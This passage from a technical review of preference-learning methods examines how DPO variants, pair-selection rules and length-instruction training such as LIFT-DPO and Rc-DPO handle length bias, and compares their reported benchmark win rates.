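On WebGPT, the reward model could barely predict preferences once length no longer helped. On RLCD, it still favored long answers, so equal numbers of longer and shorter winners don't guarantee a reward without length bias. The final models' results also varied by dataset. After PPO with the matched Stack reward model, answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 for standard PPO, and simulated annotators preferred them to standard PPO's in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, answers averaged 82 tokens instead of 94, but won only 44% of comparisons.

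More recent tests of matching with DPO are limited. *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026) trained models to describe images within a requested length. In the original pairs, 164 rejected descriptions were too short and 60 were too long, so the length comparisons mostly favored longer descriptions. When the pairs had equal numbers of each, a 32-billion-parameter model's share of descriptions that met all requirements rose by 6.5 percentage points on one set of images and 8.0 on another. A 4-billion-parameter model improved less, with no clear gain on the second set. Matching by length may not have caused these gains, because the new data also balanced vocabulary errors and each condition had only one training run.

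*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) applies balancing one step earlier. It samples a more even mix of longer and shorter winners to train the reward models that select pairs for DPO.

### Choosing the shortest of the best answers

When a model writes several answers per prompt, a developer can control length while forming the pairs and keep every prompt. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a method in which a model writes seven answers, scores each one up to eleven times and averages the scores. With $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ for the highest and lowest averages, the chosen answer is the *shortest* with a score of at least

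$$S_{\max} - \rho\,(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$$

and the rejected answer is the *longest* with a score of at most

$$S_{\min} + \rho\,(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$$

Setting $\rho$ to 0 turns off length control and pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. Suppose four answers have scores of 4.8, 4.4, 3.2 and 2.8 and lengths of 400, 200, 300 and 150 tokens, respectively. With $\rho$ at 0, the 400-token answer is the winner and the 150-token answer is the loser. With $\rho$ at 0.3, the winner is the 200-token answer and the loser is the 300-token one.

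This shrinks the difference in score from 2.0 to 1.2, and the model can no longer learn from the pair what made the best answer best. In general, the rule guarantees a score difference of only $1 - 2\rho$ times the range between the highest and lowest scores, which is 40% of the range for a $\rho$ of 0.3 and 20% for 0.4. If all the answers to a prompt are about equally good, length largely determines which one wins.

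The researchers compared several settings in the fourth round of training a Llama-3-8B model, using a simpler version of their method:

| Selection in the fourth round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before this round | 34.9% | 34.6% | 1,967 |
| Best and worst score (rho = 0) | 34.7% | 36.1% | 2,063 |
| Rho = 0.1 | 35.5% | 35.4% | 2,005 |
| Rho = 0.3 | 35.8% | 32.0% | 1,806 |
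| Filter at 2,500 characters | 32.9% | 33.3% | 1,982 |

A larger $\rho$ gave shorter answers, but the length-controlled win rate rose by only about a point. The simple length filter did worse on both win rates than no length control. In the full method, a $\rho$ of 0.4 kept the average answer at 2,003 characters in the fourth round, compared with 2,212 without length control. The original model's answers averaged 1,899 characters, so length grew by only about 5% in four rounds.

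### Subtracting length from the score

Another way to form pairs is to subtract $\alpha|y|$ from each answer's score and then pair the answers with the highest and lowest results. Unlike a fixed range of acceptable scores, this lets a long answer win if its score is high enough to offset the penalty.

As described earlier, Chen and colleagues pick the $\alpha$ that brings the average length gap between chosen and rejected answers closest to zero. In their first round, an $\alpha$ of 0.023 per character reduced the average lead of the chosen answer from 1,031 characters to −21. They then trained Zephyr-7B with no penalty, with this one and with twice as much, either on new pairs alone or on an equal mix of new pairs and the original UltraFeedback data:

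| Training data | Alpha | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs | 0 | 13.3% | 15.4% | 2,570 |
| New pairs | 0.023 | 18.9% | 19.3% | 2,109 |
| New pairs | 0.046 | 14.4% | 9.1% | 876 |
| Half new, half original | 0 | 15.9% | 19.1% | 2,600 |
| Half new, half original | 0.023 | 19.0% | 17.7% | 1,848 |
| Half new, half original | 0.046 | 14.9% | 10.8% | 1,185 |

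With new pairs alone, removing the average gap improved even the raw win rate, even though longer answers raise that rate. Doubling the penalty made answers very short and much worse. Length can still predict the winner when the average gap is zero. For example, if the chosen answer is 100 characters longer in 80% of pairs and 400 characters shorter in the rest, the gap averages zero, but picking the longer answer is right 80% of the time.

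*Thinking LLMs* (2024) rescales the scores and lengths of each prompt's answers to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then subtracts $\rho$ times the rescaled length from the rescaled score. With a $\rho$ of 0.5, an answer that is one standard deviation longer than another needs a score half a standard deviation higher to tie with it. Rescaling removes the need to choose a penalty in units of reward per token, so the same $\rho$ can work for different reward models. But it also magnifies trivial differences in length when all the answers to a prompt are about equally long.

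Results elsewhere are mixed. In *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a penalty of 0.001 per character raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 31.3% to 38.1% over three rounds of DPO. On Arena-Hard, answer length fell from 656 to 382 tokens and the score from 29.1 to 22.1. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard favors long answers, though its harder prompts may also need them. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) reports higher length-controlled win rates in every language tested, but slightly lower raw win rates in all except French.

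*Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) applied the method from *RLHF Workflow* and found that its length penalty often failed. The best setting shortened answers in the first round, but the overall reduction was small and performance declined.

### When the longer answer really was better

Balancing treats the whole advantage of longer answers as bias. In the example of 100 pairs, discarding 40 of the 70 longer winners at random multiplies the odds that a longer answer wins by 3/7. This lowers the log-odds by 0.85 in every pair, whatever the answers contain, much as a fixed bias term in the loss would. If half of that advantage was deserved, balancing removes 0.42 too much. With a beta of 0.1, the odds that a model fitting the balanced data perfectly writes the longer answer would be about 70 times lower than they should be. Ferrara and colleagues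 proved that it is impossible to determine from the votes alone how much of the advantage was deserved.

One reply is that the balanced data still include 30 pairs in which the longer answer won, so the model can learn that a worked example or a necessary warning improves an answer. It only stops learning that longer answers tend to be better overall. This reply is weaker for rules that penalize length when forming pairs, because these rules pass over long answers systematically instead of at random.

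Developers can also measure how much of a judge's preference for longer answers is deserved. *Judging the Judges* describes a test in which judges compare an answer with the same answer plus filler, or a complete answer with a copy cut to about 40% of its length. Claude slightly disfavored the filler and picked the complete answer in 96% of cases, and all five judges could recognize completeness. A developer could use the filler pairs to estimate a judge's bias toward length alone, then correct for that bias instead of the whole imbalance in favor of longer answers.

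Some developers deliberately favor longer answers. For *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a judge scored four answers to each prompt, and the chosen answer had to be longer than the rejected one. Length then predicts the winner in every pair, so the model can reduce the loss by writing longer answers.

Pairs that favor short answers can be just as harmful as pairs that favor long ones. Yamamoto and Kawahara trained a model on multiple-choice questions with short chosen answers and often longer rejected ones. Its answers averaged 28 words before training, 15 after DPO, and only two after SamPO, which left just the letter of an option. Many of the long rejected answers had been correct, and Yamamoto and Kawahara think training against them also taught the model not to give reasons.

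## Training on prompts that state a length limit

A request such as "Give me information about Coco Gauff" doesn't specify whether the user wants a few sentences or several pages. If annotators usually pick the longer answer to such requests, a model trained with DPO learns to favor longer answers. Filtering and balancing try to remove length from the comparison, but *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) puts the desired length in the prompt. The same answer can then win under one limit and lose under another, so a model has to use the limit to predict the winner.

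### How LIFT-DPO builds its pairs

The method is called length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT). It takes ordinary preference pairs and puts a sentence in front of the prompt, such as "Answer the following instruction using 200 words or less." The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside pairs whose answers differ by fewer than 10 words.
2. Copy each remaining pair with a limit 10 words above the longer answer. Both answers comply, so the original label stands.
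3. Copy it again with a random limit between the two lengths. Only the shorter answer complies, so it becomes the chosen one, whichever answer the annotator preferred.
4. Train with the ordinary DPO loss on the original pairs and both sets of copies.

Suppose the chosen answer has 250 words and the rejected one has 150:

| Limit in the prompt | 250-word answer | 150-word answer | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
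| None | – | – | 250 words (original label) |
| 300 words | Complies | Complies | 250 words (original label) |
| 200 words | Too long | Complies | 150 words (label reversed) |
| 100 words | Too long | Too long | None, so the pair must be dropped |

LIFT would use 260 words as its looser limit. It never sets a limit that both answers break, such as 100 words. Keeping the original label under that limit would reward an answer that exceeds it by 150 words. If the annotator had preferred the 150-word answer, that answer would win under both usable limits, so no label would change.

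A model that ignores the length limit cannot fit all three usable versions of this pair. It gives the 250-word answer the same margin over the other answer in each version, but that answer is preferred in only two of the three, so the average loss starts at 0.69 and cannot fall below 0.64. A model that takes the limit into account can bring the loss close to zero.

Yuan and colleagues applied LIFT to 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant, a collection of human-written conversations. The chosen answer was longer in 1,894 pairs and shorter in 1,083, and the other 223 pairs were too close in length to use. LIFT made two copies of each remaining pair, which gave 5,954 new pairs. They report that 1,083 labels were reversed, but their rule reverses the label when the chosen answer is longer, which gives 1,894.

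With that count, the shorter answer wins 68% of the new pairs, compared with 36% of the original pairs they came from. The words "or less" therefore predict a shorter winner even without the number, so a model could learn to be brief whenever it sees them.

### Benchmarks with stated limits

Yuan and colleagues added length limits to two existing benchmarks to test whether models obey them. AlpacaEval-LI has 802 of AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, leaving out three that already specified a length. The limit for each prompt is the length of the shortest of the answers that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large gave to the original version. That answer is also the baseline, so the baseline always meets the limit. MT-Bench-LI has 240 prompts, made from 80 questions with three limits each.

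An answer that exceeds the limit loses automatically. If it complies, a GPT-4 judge compares it with the baseline without seeing the limit. Dividing the win rate by the share of compliant answers therefore gives the win rate among those answers, which the last column shows for AlpacaEval-LI:

| Model | Answers over the limit | Win rate | Win rate among compliant answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 29.2% | 58% |
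| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 39.0% | 35.7% | 59% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52% |
| Mistral Large | 17.6% | 28.8% | 35% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% |

Llama-3-70B-Instruct had the highest win rate because it rarely exceeded the length limit. The limits were strict, since each was the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. The models tested are from 2024.

LIFT-DPO greatly reduced violations in models that often broke the limit after ordinary DPO:

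| Starting model | Over the limit, DPO | Over the limit, LIFT-DPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, LIFT-DPO | Among compliant answers, DPO | Among compliant answers, LIFT-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Base | 65.8% | 7.1% | 4.6% | 13.6% | 13% | 15% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 15.1% | 2.7% | 10.4% | 14.2% | 12% | 15% |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 58.1% | 6.1% | 5.0% | 11.1% | 12% | 12% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7.1% | 3.1% | 25.1% | 25.6% | 27% | 26% |

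The win rate among compliant answers hardly changed, so most of the gain in win rate comes from breaking fewer limits. The comparison of compliant answers is approximate because the two methods complied on different prompts. On MT-Bench-LI, LIFT-DPO also reduced violations for all four models and raised their win rates.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers exceeded the limit less often after LIFT-DPO than after DPO, even though they were longer, averaging 161 words instead of 143. The model evidently adjusted the length of its answers to the stated limit, so the models did not simply learn to write as little as possible.

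R-DPO cannot adjust to the limit in a prompt because its length penalty is the same for every prompt. With an $\alpha$ of 0.1, it lowered Llama-2-70B-Base's violation rate only to 45.0%. Yuan and colleagues report that they had to reverse the sign of the length term in the R-DPO paper. The model's answers did get shorter, so the sign they used is probably correct. When they reduced every limit to a tenth of its value, almost all of the DPO model's answers were too long, while LIFT-DPO's violation rate stayed below 10%. They do not report whether answers under such tight limits were still good.

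The training prompts all stated the length limit in the same sentence, and none asked for a minimum length, so these results don't show whether the models would obey a minimum or a limit written in a user's own words.

### Comparing prompts instead of answers

*Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models can favor longer answers without being able to judge whether an answer follows a length instruction. Reward models trained on OpenAssistant picked the chosen answer about 60% of the time even when the prompt was replaced with an unrelated one. But when two answers had the same content and only one met a stated limit, the models picked the right one about half the time, no better than chance.

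Their remedy is to compare two prompts for the same answer. Let $x^-$ be the original prompt $x$ with a limit that the chosen answer breaks, and $x^+$ the original prompt with a limit that the rejected answer meets. The response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model (Rc-BT) assumes that

- the chosen answer suits $x$ better than $x^-$, and
- the rejected answer suits $x^+$ better than $x$.

In the example, both could use a limit of 200 words. The 250-word answer would then suit the plain prompt better than the prompt with the limit, and the 150-word answer would suit the prompt with the limit better.

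To derive a DPO version, Cai and colleagues treat the answer as given and the prompt as the choice. The partition function then depends only on the answer, so it cancels when the two sides share an answer. The derivation leaves $\pi(x \mid y)$, the probability of a prompt given an answer, which a language model does not compute directly. Bayes' rule replaces it with $\pi(x,y)/\pi(y)$, and $\pi(y)$ cancels as well. The Rc-DPO loss is

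$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Rc-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta H(x,y_w) - \beta H(x^-,y_w)\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta H(x^+,y_l) - \beta H(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

$$H(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(x,y) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x,y)$$

Here $\pi(x,y)$ is the probability of the prompt and answer together. Cai and colleagues train on these comparisons together with the original preference pairs.

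Each comparison has the same answer on both sides, so a difference in answer length cannot inflate its margin. However, the annotators' preference for length is still present. Write $D(x)$ for the logarithm of the policy's odds of answering the prompt $x$ with $y_w$ rather than $y_l$. If $x^-$ and $x^+$ are the same prompt $x'$, the first update has the direction

$$\tfrac{\beta}{2}\big[\nabla_\theta D(x) - \nabla_\theta D(x')\big]$$

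The first term is DPO's update on the original pair, and the second is its update on LIFT's reversed pair. Rc-DPO and LIFT-DPO therefore train similarly at first and differ later, when their margins weight the comparisons differently. Each Rc-DPO comparison involves only one answer, so Rc-DPO can also use a limit that both answers break, which LIFT has to avoid.

Both kinds of comparison are necessary. With only one kind, the reward models' accuracy on length instructions fell to between 33% and 46%. If the prompt with a limit is always the worse match, a model can learn to lower the score whenever the prompt states a limit, regardless of the number.

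With both kinds, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy as a reward model rose from 49% to 93% on length instructions and from 56% to 72% on quality comparisons. For the quality comparisons, GPT-4o had rewritten the answers so that the better one was longer in half the pairs.

### Rc-DPO under minimum and maximum limits

In their DPO experiments, Cai and colleagues compared Rc-DPO with LIFT-plus, their extension of LIFT that adds "or more" limits. They used the AlpacaEval-LI limits, which average 180 words, both as maximums and as minimums. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's, and ties don't count as wins.

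| Model and method | Words, "or less" | Limit met | Win rate | Words, "or more" | Limit met | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base, DPO | 424 | 13.6% | 35.4% | 449 | 89.0% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base, LIFT-plus | 7 | 98.8% | 0.3% | 664 | 99.8% | 9.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base, Rc-DPO | 119 | 94.5% | 65.0% | 430 | 97.5% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO | 150 | 87.7% | 43.9% | 279 | 98.3% | 45.1% |
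| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LIFT-plus | 35 | 100% | 1.0% | 413 | 99.9% | 33.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Rc-DPO | 90 | 100% | 64.7% | 280 | 99.9% | 59.9% |

LIFT-plus seems to have taught the models to respond to "or less" and "or more" while largely ignoring the number. The label counts in LIFT's data would allow this shortcut. The surplus of rejected tokens in pairs with shorter winners probably made the collapse worse. Rc-DPO avoided the collapse, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still used only half the words it was allowed.

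The original LIFT-DPO models wrote 140 to 161 words on average under the same maximum limits, so the collapse is not evidence that the method fails as originally published. Yuan and colleagues stopped training when the win rate on validation prompts fell, whereas Cai and colleagues trained every model for five epochs.

### Exact lengths

Prompts in later work often ask for an exact length or a narrow range, and most of the improvement there comes from supervised fine-tuning. In *Controlled Diversity*, Schenke and Baumann (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on prompts that stated the reference answer's length in characters, letters, seconds of speech or centimeters of print. The average deviation from the target was 108% before training and 6.05% after three epochs of supervised fine-tuning. Further training with DPO lowered it to 4.64%, though results for characters and speech got worse. ORPO, which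 includes a fine-tuning term, reached 3.12%. The final models could not transfer the skill to word counts, which they had not been trained on.

*Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* reports similar results for models told to write descriptions of 10 to 14 or 20 to 24 words. With prompting alone, 87% of the 4-billion-parameter model's descriptions were within two words of the range, but only 53% of the 32-billion-parameter model's were. Supervised fine-tuning raised both figures to about 97%, and DPO changed them by little more than one percentage point.

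This may be because a supervised example shows what an answer of exactly the requested length looks like, while a preference pair shows only that one answer met the requirement and the other did not.

It is also harder to score well on newer benchmarks by writing very little. *LARFT* (2026) reports the share of answers acceptably close to the target length and the average relative deviation from it, both measures taken from *LIFEBench* (Zhang et al., 2025), a benchmark of length instructions. Zhang et al. found that reasoning models followed length instructions best, ahead of models specialized in long texts.

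Some researchers control length without training the model. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) has the model write countdown markers as it generates text, because transformers have no built-in counter. *Plan-and-Write* (Akinfaderin, 2025) asks the model to plan its answer and count its words, which improved length adherence by up to 37.6% in some models. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) feeds the current length back to the model as it writes, but warns that quality may suffer when the allowed range is strict.

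### Answer length when no limit is given

Liu and colleagues describe LIFT-DPO as a way to mitigate length bias in the training data. Yet the original pairs stay in the mix with their labels unchanged, so a model can learn to obey limits and still write long answers whenever there is none. Both groups measured this on the standard AlpacaEval prompts:

| Starting model | Method | Words after DPO | Words after training with limits | Change |
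|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Base | LIFT-DPO | 211 | 220 | +4% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | LIFT-DPO | 218 | 242 | +11% |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | LIFT-DPO | 188 | 158 | −16% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | LIFT-DPO | 308 | 285 | −7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | Rc-DPO | 517 | 208 | −60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Rc-DPO | 261 | 228 | −13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | Rc-DPO | 436 | 202 | −54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Rc-DPO | 248 | 205 | −17% |

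LIFT-DPO had no consistent effect. On MT-Bench without length limits, it lengthened Llama-2-70B-Base's answers from 189 to 275 words. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 0.2 to 2.3 points for three models and fell from 23.3% to 20.5% for Llama-2-70B-Chat. These models were an easy test, however, because ordinary DPO had hardly made the instruction-tuned ones more verbose. It lengthened Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers from 303 to 308 words and shortened Llama-2-70B-Chat's from 296 to 218.

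Rc-DPO shortened the answers of all four models, and its win rates against the starting models were 12 to 22 points higher than DPO's. It shortened answers most for the two base models, whose answers were unusually long after DPO. Yuan and colleagues also trained base models on OpenAssistant pairs, but their models' answers were only about 200 words long after DPO. Some of Rc-DPO's advantage may therefore depend on an overtrained baseline. The instruction-tuned models, whose answers became 13% and 17% shorter, are probably a better guide to its usual effect.

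The win rates are less convincing, because the judge's instructions listed conciseness as a criterion, which favored the shorter answers. On prompts that stated no limit, training with LIFT-plus also shortened all four models' answers, by 25% to 64%, but it lowered the win rates of three of the models.

A developer can also state a limit in every prompt instead of depending on this side effect. Yuan and colleagues tried a range of limits with their LIFT-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and its length-controlled win rate varied from 23% to 29%. It beat the original model at the best setting, but someone still has to choose a suitable limit for each kind of request.

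## Whether judges and users prefer the length-corrected models

In the papers that introduced SimPO, SamPO and LD-DPO, the new method beat plain DPO on open-ended questions by about two to nine points of length-controlled win rate. Researchers who had not proposed a length correction themselves have mostly found smaller differences, though in one case DPO led by a large margin.

### Reading the two win rates together

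Length affects AlpacaEval 2's raw and length-controlled win rates differently. The table shows four examples of how a method changed both rates relative to plain DPO on the same starting model.

| Method and model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Answer length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-DPO, Mistral-Base | 12.5% to 12.8% | 15.1% to 17.4% | −10% | Meng and colleagues |
| SamPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.3% to 29.0% | 23.2% to 32.0% | −11% | Lu and colleagues |
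| R-DPO, Tulu2-13B | 10.7% to 7.5% | 15.0% to 13.4% | −33% | Lu and colleagues |
| CPO, Mistral-Instruct | 24.9% to 28.8% | 26.8% to 23.8% | +79% | Meng and colleagues |

On Mistral-Base, the judge rated R-DPO's answers about as highly as DPO's, although they were 10% shorter. The length correction adds the estimated number of points R-DPO lost by writing less. If that estimate is right, the answers improved, but if it is too high, they may only have become shorter.

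The judge preferred SamPO's shorter answers even before any correction for length, so something other than length must have improved. When the raw and corrected win rates both fall, as they did for R-DPO on Tulu2-13B, the model has probably lost content along with the extra words. CPO had a higher raw win rate, but the gain disappeared after correcting for its much longer answers.

SimPO often raises both the raw and length-controlled win rates while making answers longer. The raw gain then reflects both quality and length, and only the length-controlled rate can separate the two.

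### SimPO and R-DPO against DPO

Meng and colleagues compared the three methods in their four original settings and later repeated the Llama-3-Instruct experiment, using a stronger reward model to choose the winning responses.

| Setting | Length-controlled, DPO | Length-controlled, R-DPO | Length-controlled, SimPO | Raw, DPO | Raw, R-DPO | Raw, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1% | 17.4% | 21.5% | 12.5% | 12.8% | 20.8% |
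| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8% | 27.3% | 32.1% | 24.9% | 24.5% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2% | 17.6% | 22.0% | 15.5% | 14.4% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3% | 41.1% | 44.7% | 37.9% | 37.8% | 40.5% |
| Llama-3-Instruct, stronger reward model | 48.2% | 48.0% | 53.7% | 47.5% | 45.8% | 47.5% |

SimPO beat DPO on both raw and length-controlled win rates in all four original settings. In the three where its answers were longer than DPO's, its raw gain was larger than its length-controlled gain. On Mistral-Instruct, for example, SimPO's raw rate was 9.9 points higher than DPO's and its length-controlled rate was 5.3 points higher, which suggests that almost half of the raw gain came from answers that were 21% longer. On Llama-3-Instruct, where SimPO's answers were slightly shorter, the length-controlled gain was larger.

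R-DPO's win rates differed little from DPO's. In the four original settings, its raw win rate was within 1.1 points of DPO's, and these rates have a standard deviation of about one point. With the stronger reward model, R-DPO's raw win rate was 1.7 points lower than DPO's. Its length-controlled win rate was clearly higher only on Mistral-Base.

With the stronger reward model, DPO and SimPO tied at a raw win rate of 47.5%. SimPO's answers were 11% shorter, so its 5.5-point lead in length-controlled win rate comes entirely from the metric's correction for length. The new labels raised DPO's length-controlled rate by 7.9 points, compared with 4.4 points from switching from DPO to SimPO on the old labels. Raheja and Pochhi cite a similar result from an earlier study, in which better preference data improved results by 8% and replacing DPO with PPO improved them by 2.5%.

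Meng and colleagues conclude that differences between algorithms shrink as the starting model and the data improve. The raw win rates support this, but SimPO's lead in length-controlled win rate grew.

SimPO also beat DPO on Arena-Hard, which has no length correction, by 6.2 points on Mistral-Base, 4.7 on Mistral-Instruct, 7.5 on Llama-3-Base and 1.2 on Llama-3-Instruct. SimPO's answers were 25% longer than DPO's on Llama-3-Base, where its lead was largest, and 5% shorter on Llama-3-Instruct, where its lead was within the margin of error. Length cannot explain everything, however, since SimPO's answers were only 4% longer on Mistral-Instruct. CPO beat SimPO by 1.6 points in that setting with answers about 50% longer, and Meng and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard favors long answers.

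A length correction also leaves a judge's other preferences in place. In one published example, a user asks how to tell whether someone is interested in a conversation or only being polite. The DPO model lists six signs, while the SimPO model groups its advice under headings. Meng and colleagues consider the SimPO answer easier to read. A judge that likes headings would also prefer it, and that preference would raise SimPO's length-controlled win rate just as a better answer would.

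### LD-DPO against the other methods

Liu and colleagues, who proposed LD-DPO, compared it with earlier corrections on six starting models. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | SamPO | LD-DPO | Length, LD-DPO against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B-Base | 6.7% | 7.6% | 7.3% | 8.8% | 10.4% | −22% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 25.5% | 26.3% | 26.4% | 26.1% | 28.2% | −8% |
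| Llama-3-8B-Base | 12.6% | 12.2% | 10.0% | 14.6% | 16.8% | −39% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.2% | 41.1% | 39.1% | 40.8% | 44.0% | −22% |
| Qwen2-7B-Base | 10.2% | 8.8% | 12.1% | 10.9% | 12.1% | −24% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 35.6% | 38.9% | 35.1% | 37.1% | 40.9% | −19% |

LD-DPO scored highest on all six models, though it led SimPO by only 0.06 points on Qwen2-7B-Base. SimPO scored below DPO on three of the six.

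The comparison favors LD-DPO, because Liu and colleagues tried ten values of its $\alpha$ and reported the best, but used one setting for each of the other methods. An $\alpha$ of 1 is plain DPO, so the best of the ten should never do worse than DPO. If $\alpha$ had no effect and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs would still beat a single run by about 1.5 points on average. LD-DPO led DPO by 1.9 to 5.3 points, so selection could account for part of the advantage but probably not all.

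The main comparison does not include raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2, but they are available from Arena-Hard for the three instruction-tuned models. LD-DPO scored about the same as DPO on Llama2-13B-Chat (10.1% against 10.2%) and Llama-3-8B-Instruct (28.0% against 27.6%), and much higher on Qwen2-7B-Instruct (31.2% against 23.4%). Its answers were 9% to 13% shorter than DPO's, so the judge rated shorter answers about as highly or higher, even without a correction for length. The Qwen2 result may partly reflect a weak baseline, since DPO barely improved on the starting model's 22.9%, while R-DPO reached 29.1%.

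### Why the rankings disagree

The results conflict most clearly for Llama-3-8B-Base. Meng and colleagues report 22.0% for SimPO and 18.2% for DPO, while Liu and colleagues report 10.0% for SimPO and 12.6% for DPO. Both groups fine-tuned the model on UltraChat and then trained it on UltraFeedback. SimPO's settings cannot explain the reversal, because both groups used a beta of 2.0, a target margin of 1.0 and similar learning rates ($6 \times 10^{-7}$ and $5 \times 10^{-7}$, respectively).

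Liu's group also ran supervised fine-tuning for three epochs instead of one and used batches of 32 pairs instead of 128, so each epoch of preference training had four times as many updates. The extra updates could hurt SimPO more than DPO because SimPO has no reference model, but neither group tested this.

The groups also used different judges. For the same Llama-3-8B-Instruct weights, before any further training, Lu and colleagues report a length-controlled win rate of 22.9%, Meng and colleagues report 26.0%, and Liu and colleagues, who used a later version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, report 38.3%. The groups must also have generated the answers differently, because the average answer had 421 tokens in Lu's evaluation and 326 in Liu's. Scores from different papers are therefore not comparable, even on the same benchmark.

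Training data can matter as much as the method. Lu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SimPO on UltraFeedback and measured a length-controlled win rate of 31.3%. In the same evaluation, the SimPO model that Meng's group released reached 43.4%. Meng's group also started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct but trained it on its own answers, at a higher learning rate.

Meng and colleagues later varied the learning rate alone, continuing from the same model:

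| Training | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| SimPO, learning rate $4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 38.8% |
| SimPO, learning rate $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 44.6% |
| DPO | 48.2% |
| SimPO, learning rate $10^{-6}$ | 53.7% |

SimPO was either 9.4 points behind DPO or 5.5 points ahead, depending on the learning rate. The learning rate mattered much less with Gemma-2-9B, where SimPO scored between 71.0% and 72.4% at three different rates.

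### Comparisons with wider tuning

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned eight methods, including DPO, SimPO and ORPO, on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They tested far smaller values of DPO's beta than the other two groups:

| Study | DPO | R-DPO | SimPO | Learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Beta from 0.01 to 0.1 | Alpha from 0.05 to 1.0 | Two betas, six margins | Four per method |
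| Liu and colleagues | Beta 0.1 | Alpha 0.05 | Beta 2.0, margin 1.0 | One for all methods |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Beta from 0.001 to 0.1 | – | Betas from 0.05 to 10 | One to four per method |

The best beta for DPO was 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 on Mistral 7B, both below the smallest value in the other studies. The Mistral experiment used the same base model and datasets as Mistral-Base, so Meng's group may have underestimated DPO there. However, they gave DPO a small advantage on Llama-3-Base by choosing the sampling temperature based on DPO's results and using it for every method. A small beta also tended to lengthen answers in the Pythia experiments, so better tuning could make DPO stronger but more verbose.

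The range of $\alpha$ tested for R-DPO may have been even less suitable. The smallest value in either study was 0.05, ten times the value that worked on MultiPref and probably far too strong for answers of several hundred tokens. In Liu's experiments, R-DPO's answers were shorter than the starting model's in five of six settings, as expected if the penalty was too strong. In Meng's experiments, they were only 1% to 10% shorter than DPO's, so Meng's code may have scaled the penalty differently.

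Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned more widely and found only small differences between DPO and the length-normalized methods. On Reddit summaries, GPT-4o preferred the DPO model's output to the reference in 91.2% of 500 comparisons and the SimPO model's in 91.6%. On Arena-Hard, the Llama 3.1 8B models reached 19.0% with DPO, 20.9% with ORPO and 21.5% with SimPO, with overlapping confidence intervals of about two points in each direction. SimPO might have done better with more tuning, because the study tried only one learning rate and a fixed ratio of margin to beta for it on this model. On Mistral 7B, SimPO was best on Arena-Hard, but IPO, which does not normalize for length, had the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

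On the two larger models, every method whose loss compares the two answers in a pair did better than every method whose loss scores each answer on its own. Length normalization did not separate good methods from bad ones in this way. SimPO and ORPO did well with it, but DPO and IPO also did well without it. ASFT, which normalizes but scores each answer separately, came last on Arena-Hard with Llama 3.1 8B.

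The comparison in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* favors DPO much more strongly, with AlpacaEval 2 scores of 36.1 for DPO and 28.4 for SimPO. Both were trained from the Tulu 3 8B fine-tuned model on response pairs written by two small Qwen models. The researchers tried four combinations of SimPO's beta and margin, but their highest learning rate was $3 \times 10^{-7}$, half of what Meng's group used for Llama-3-Base and less than a third of what it used for Llama-3-Instruct. SimPO lost 15 points on Llama-3-Instruct when the learning rate was too low, so a low learning rate may also have reduced its score here.

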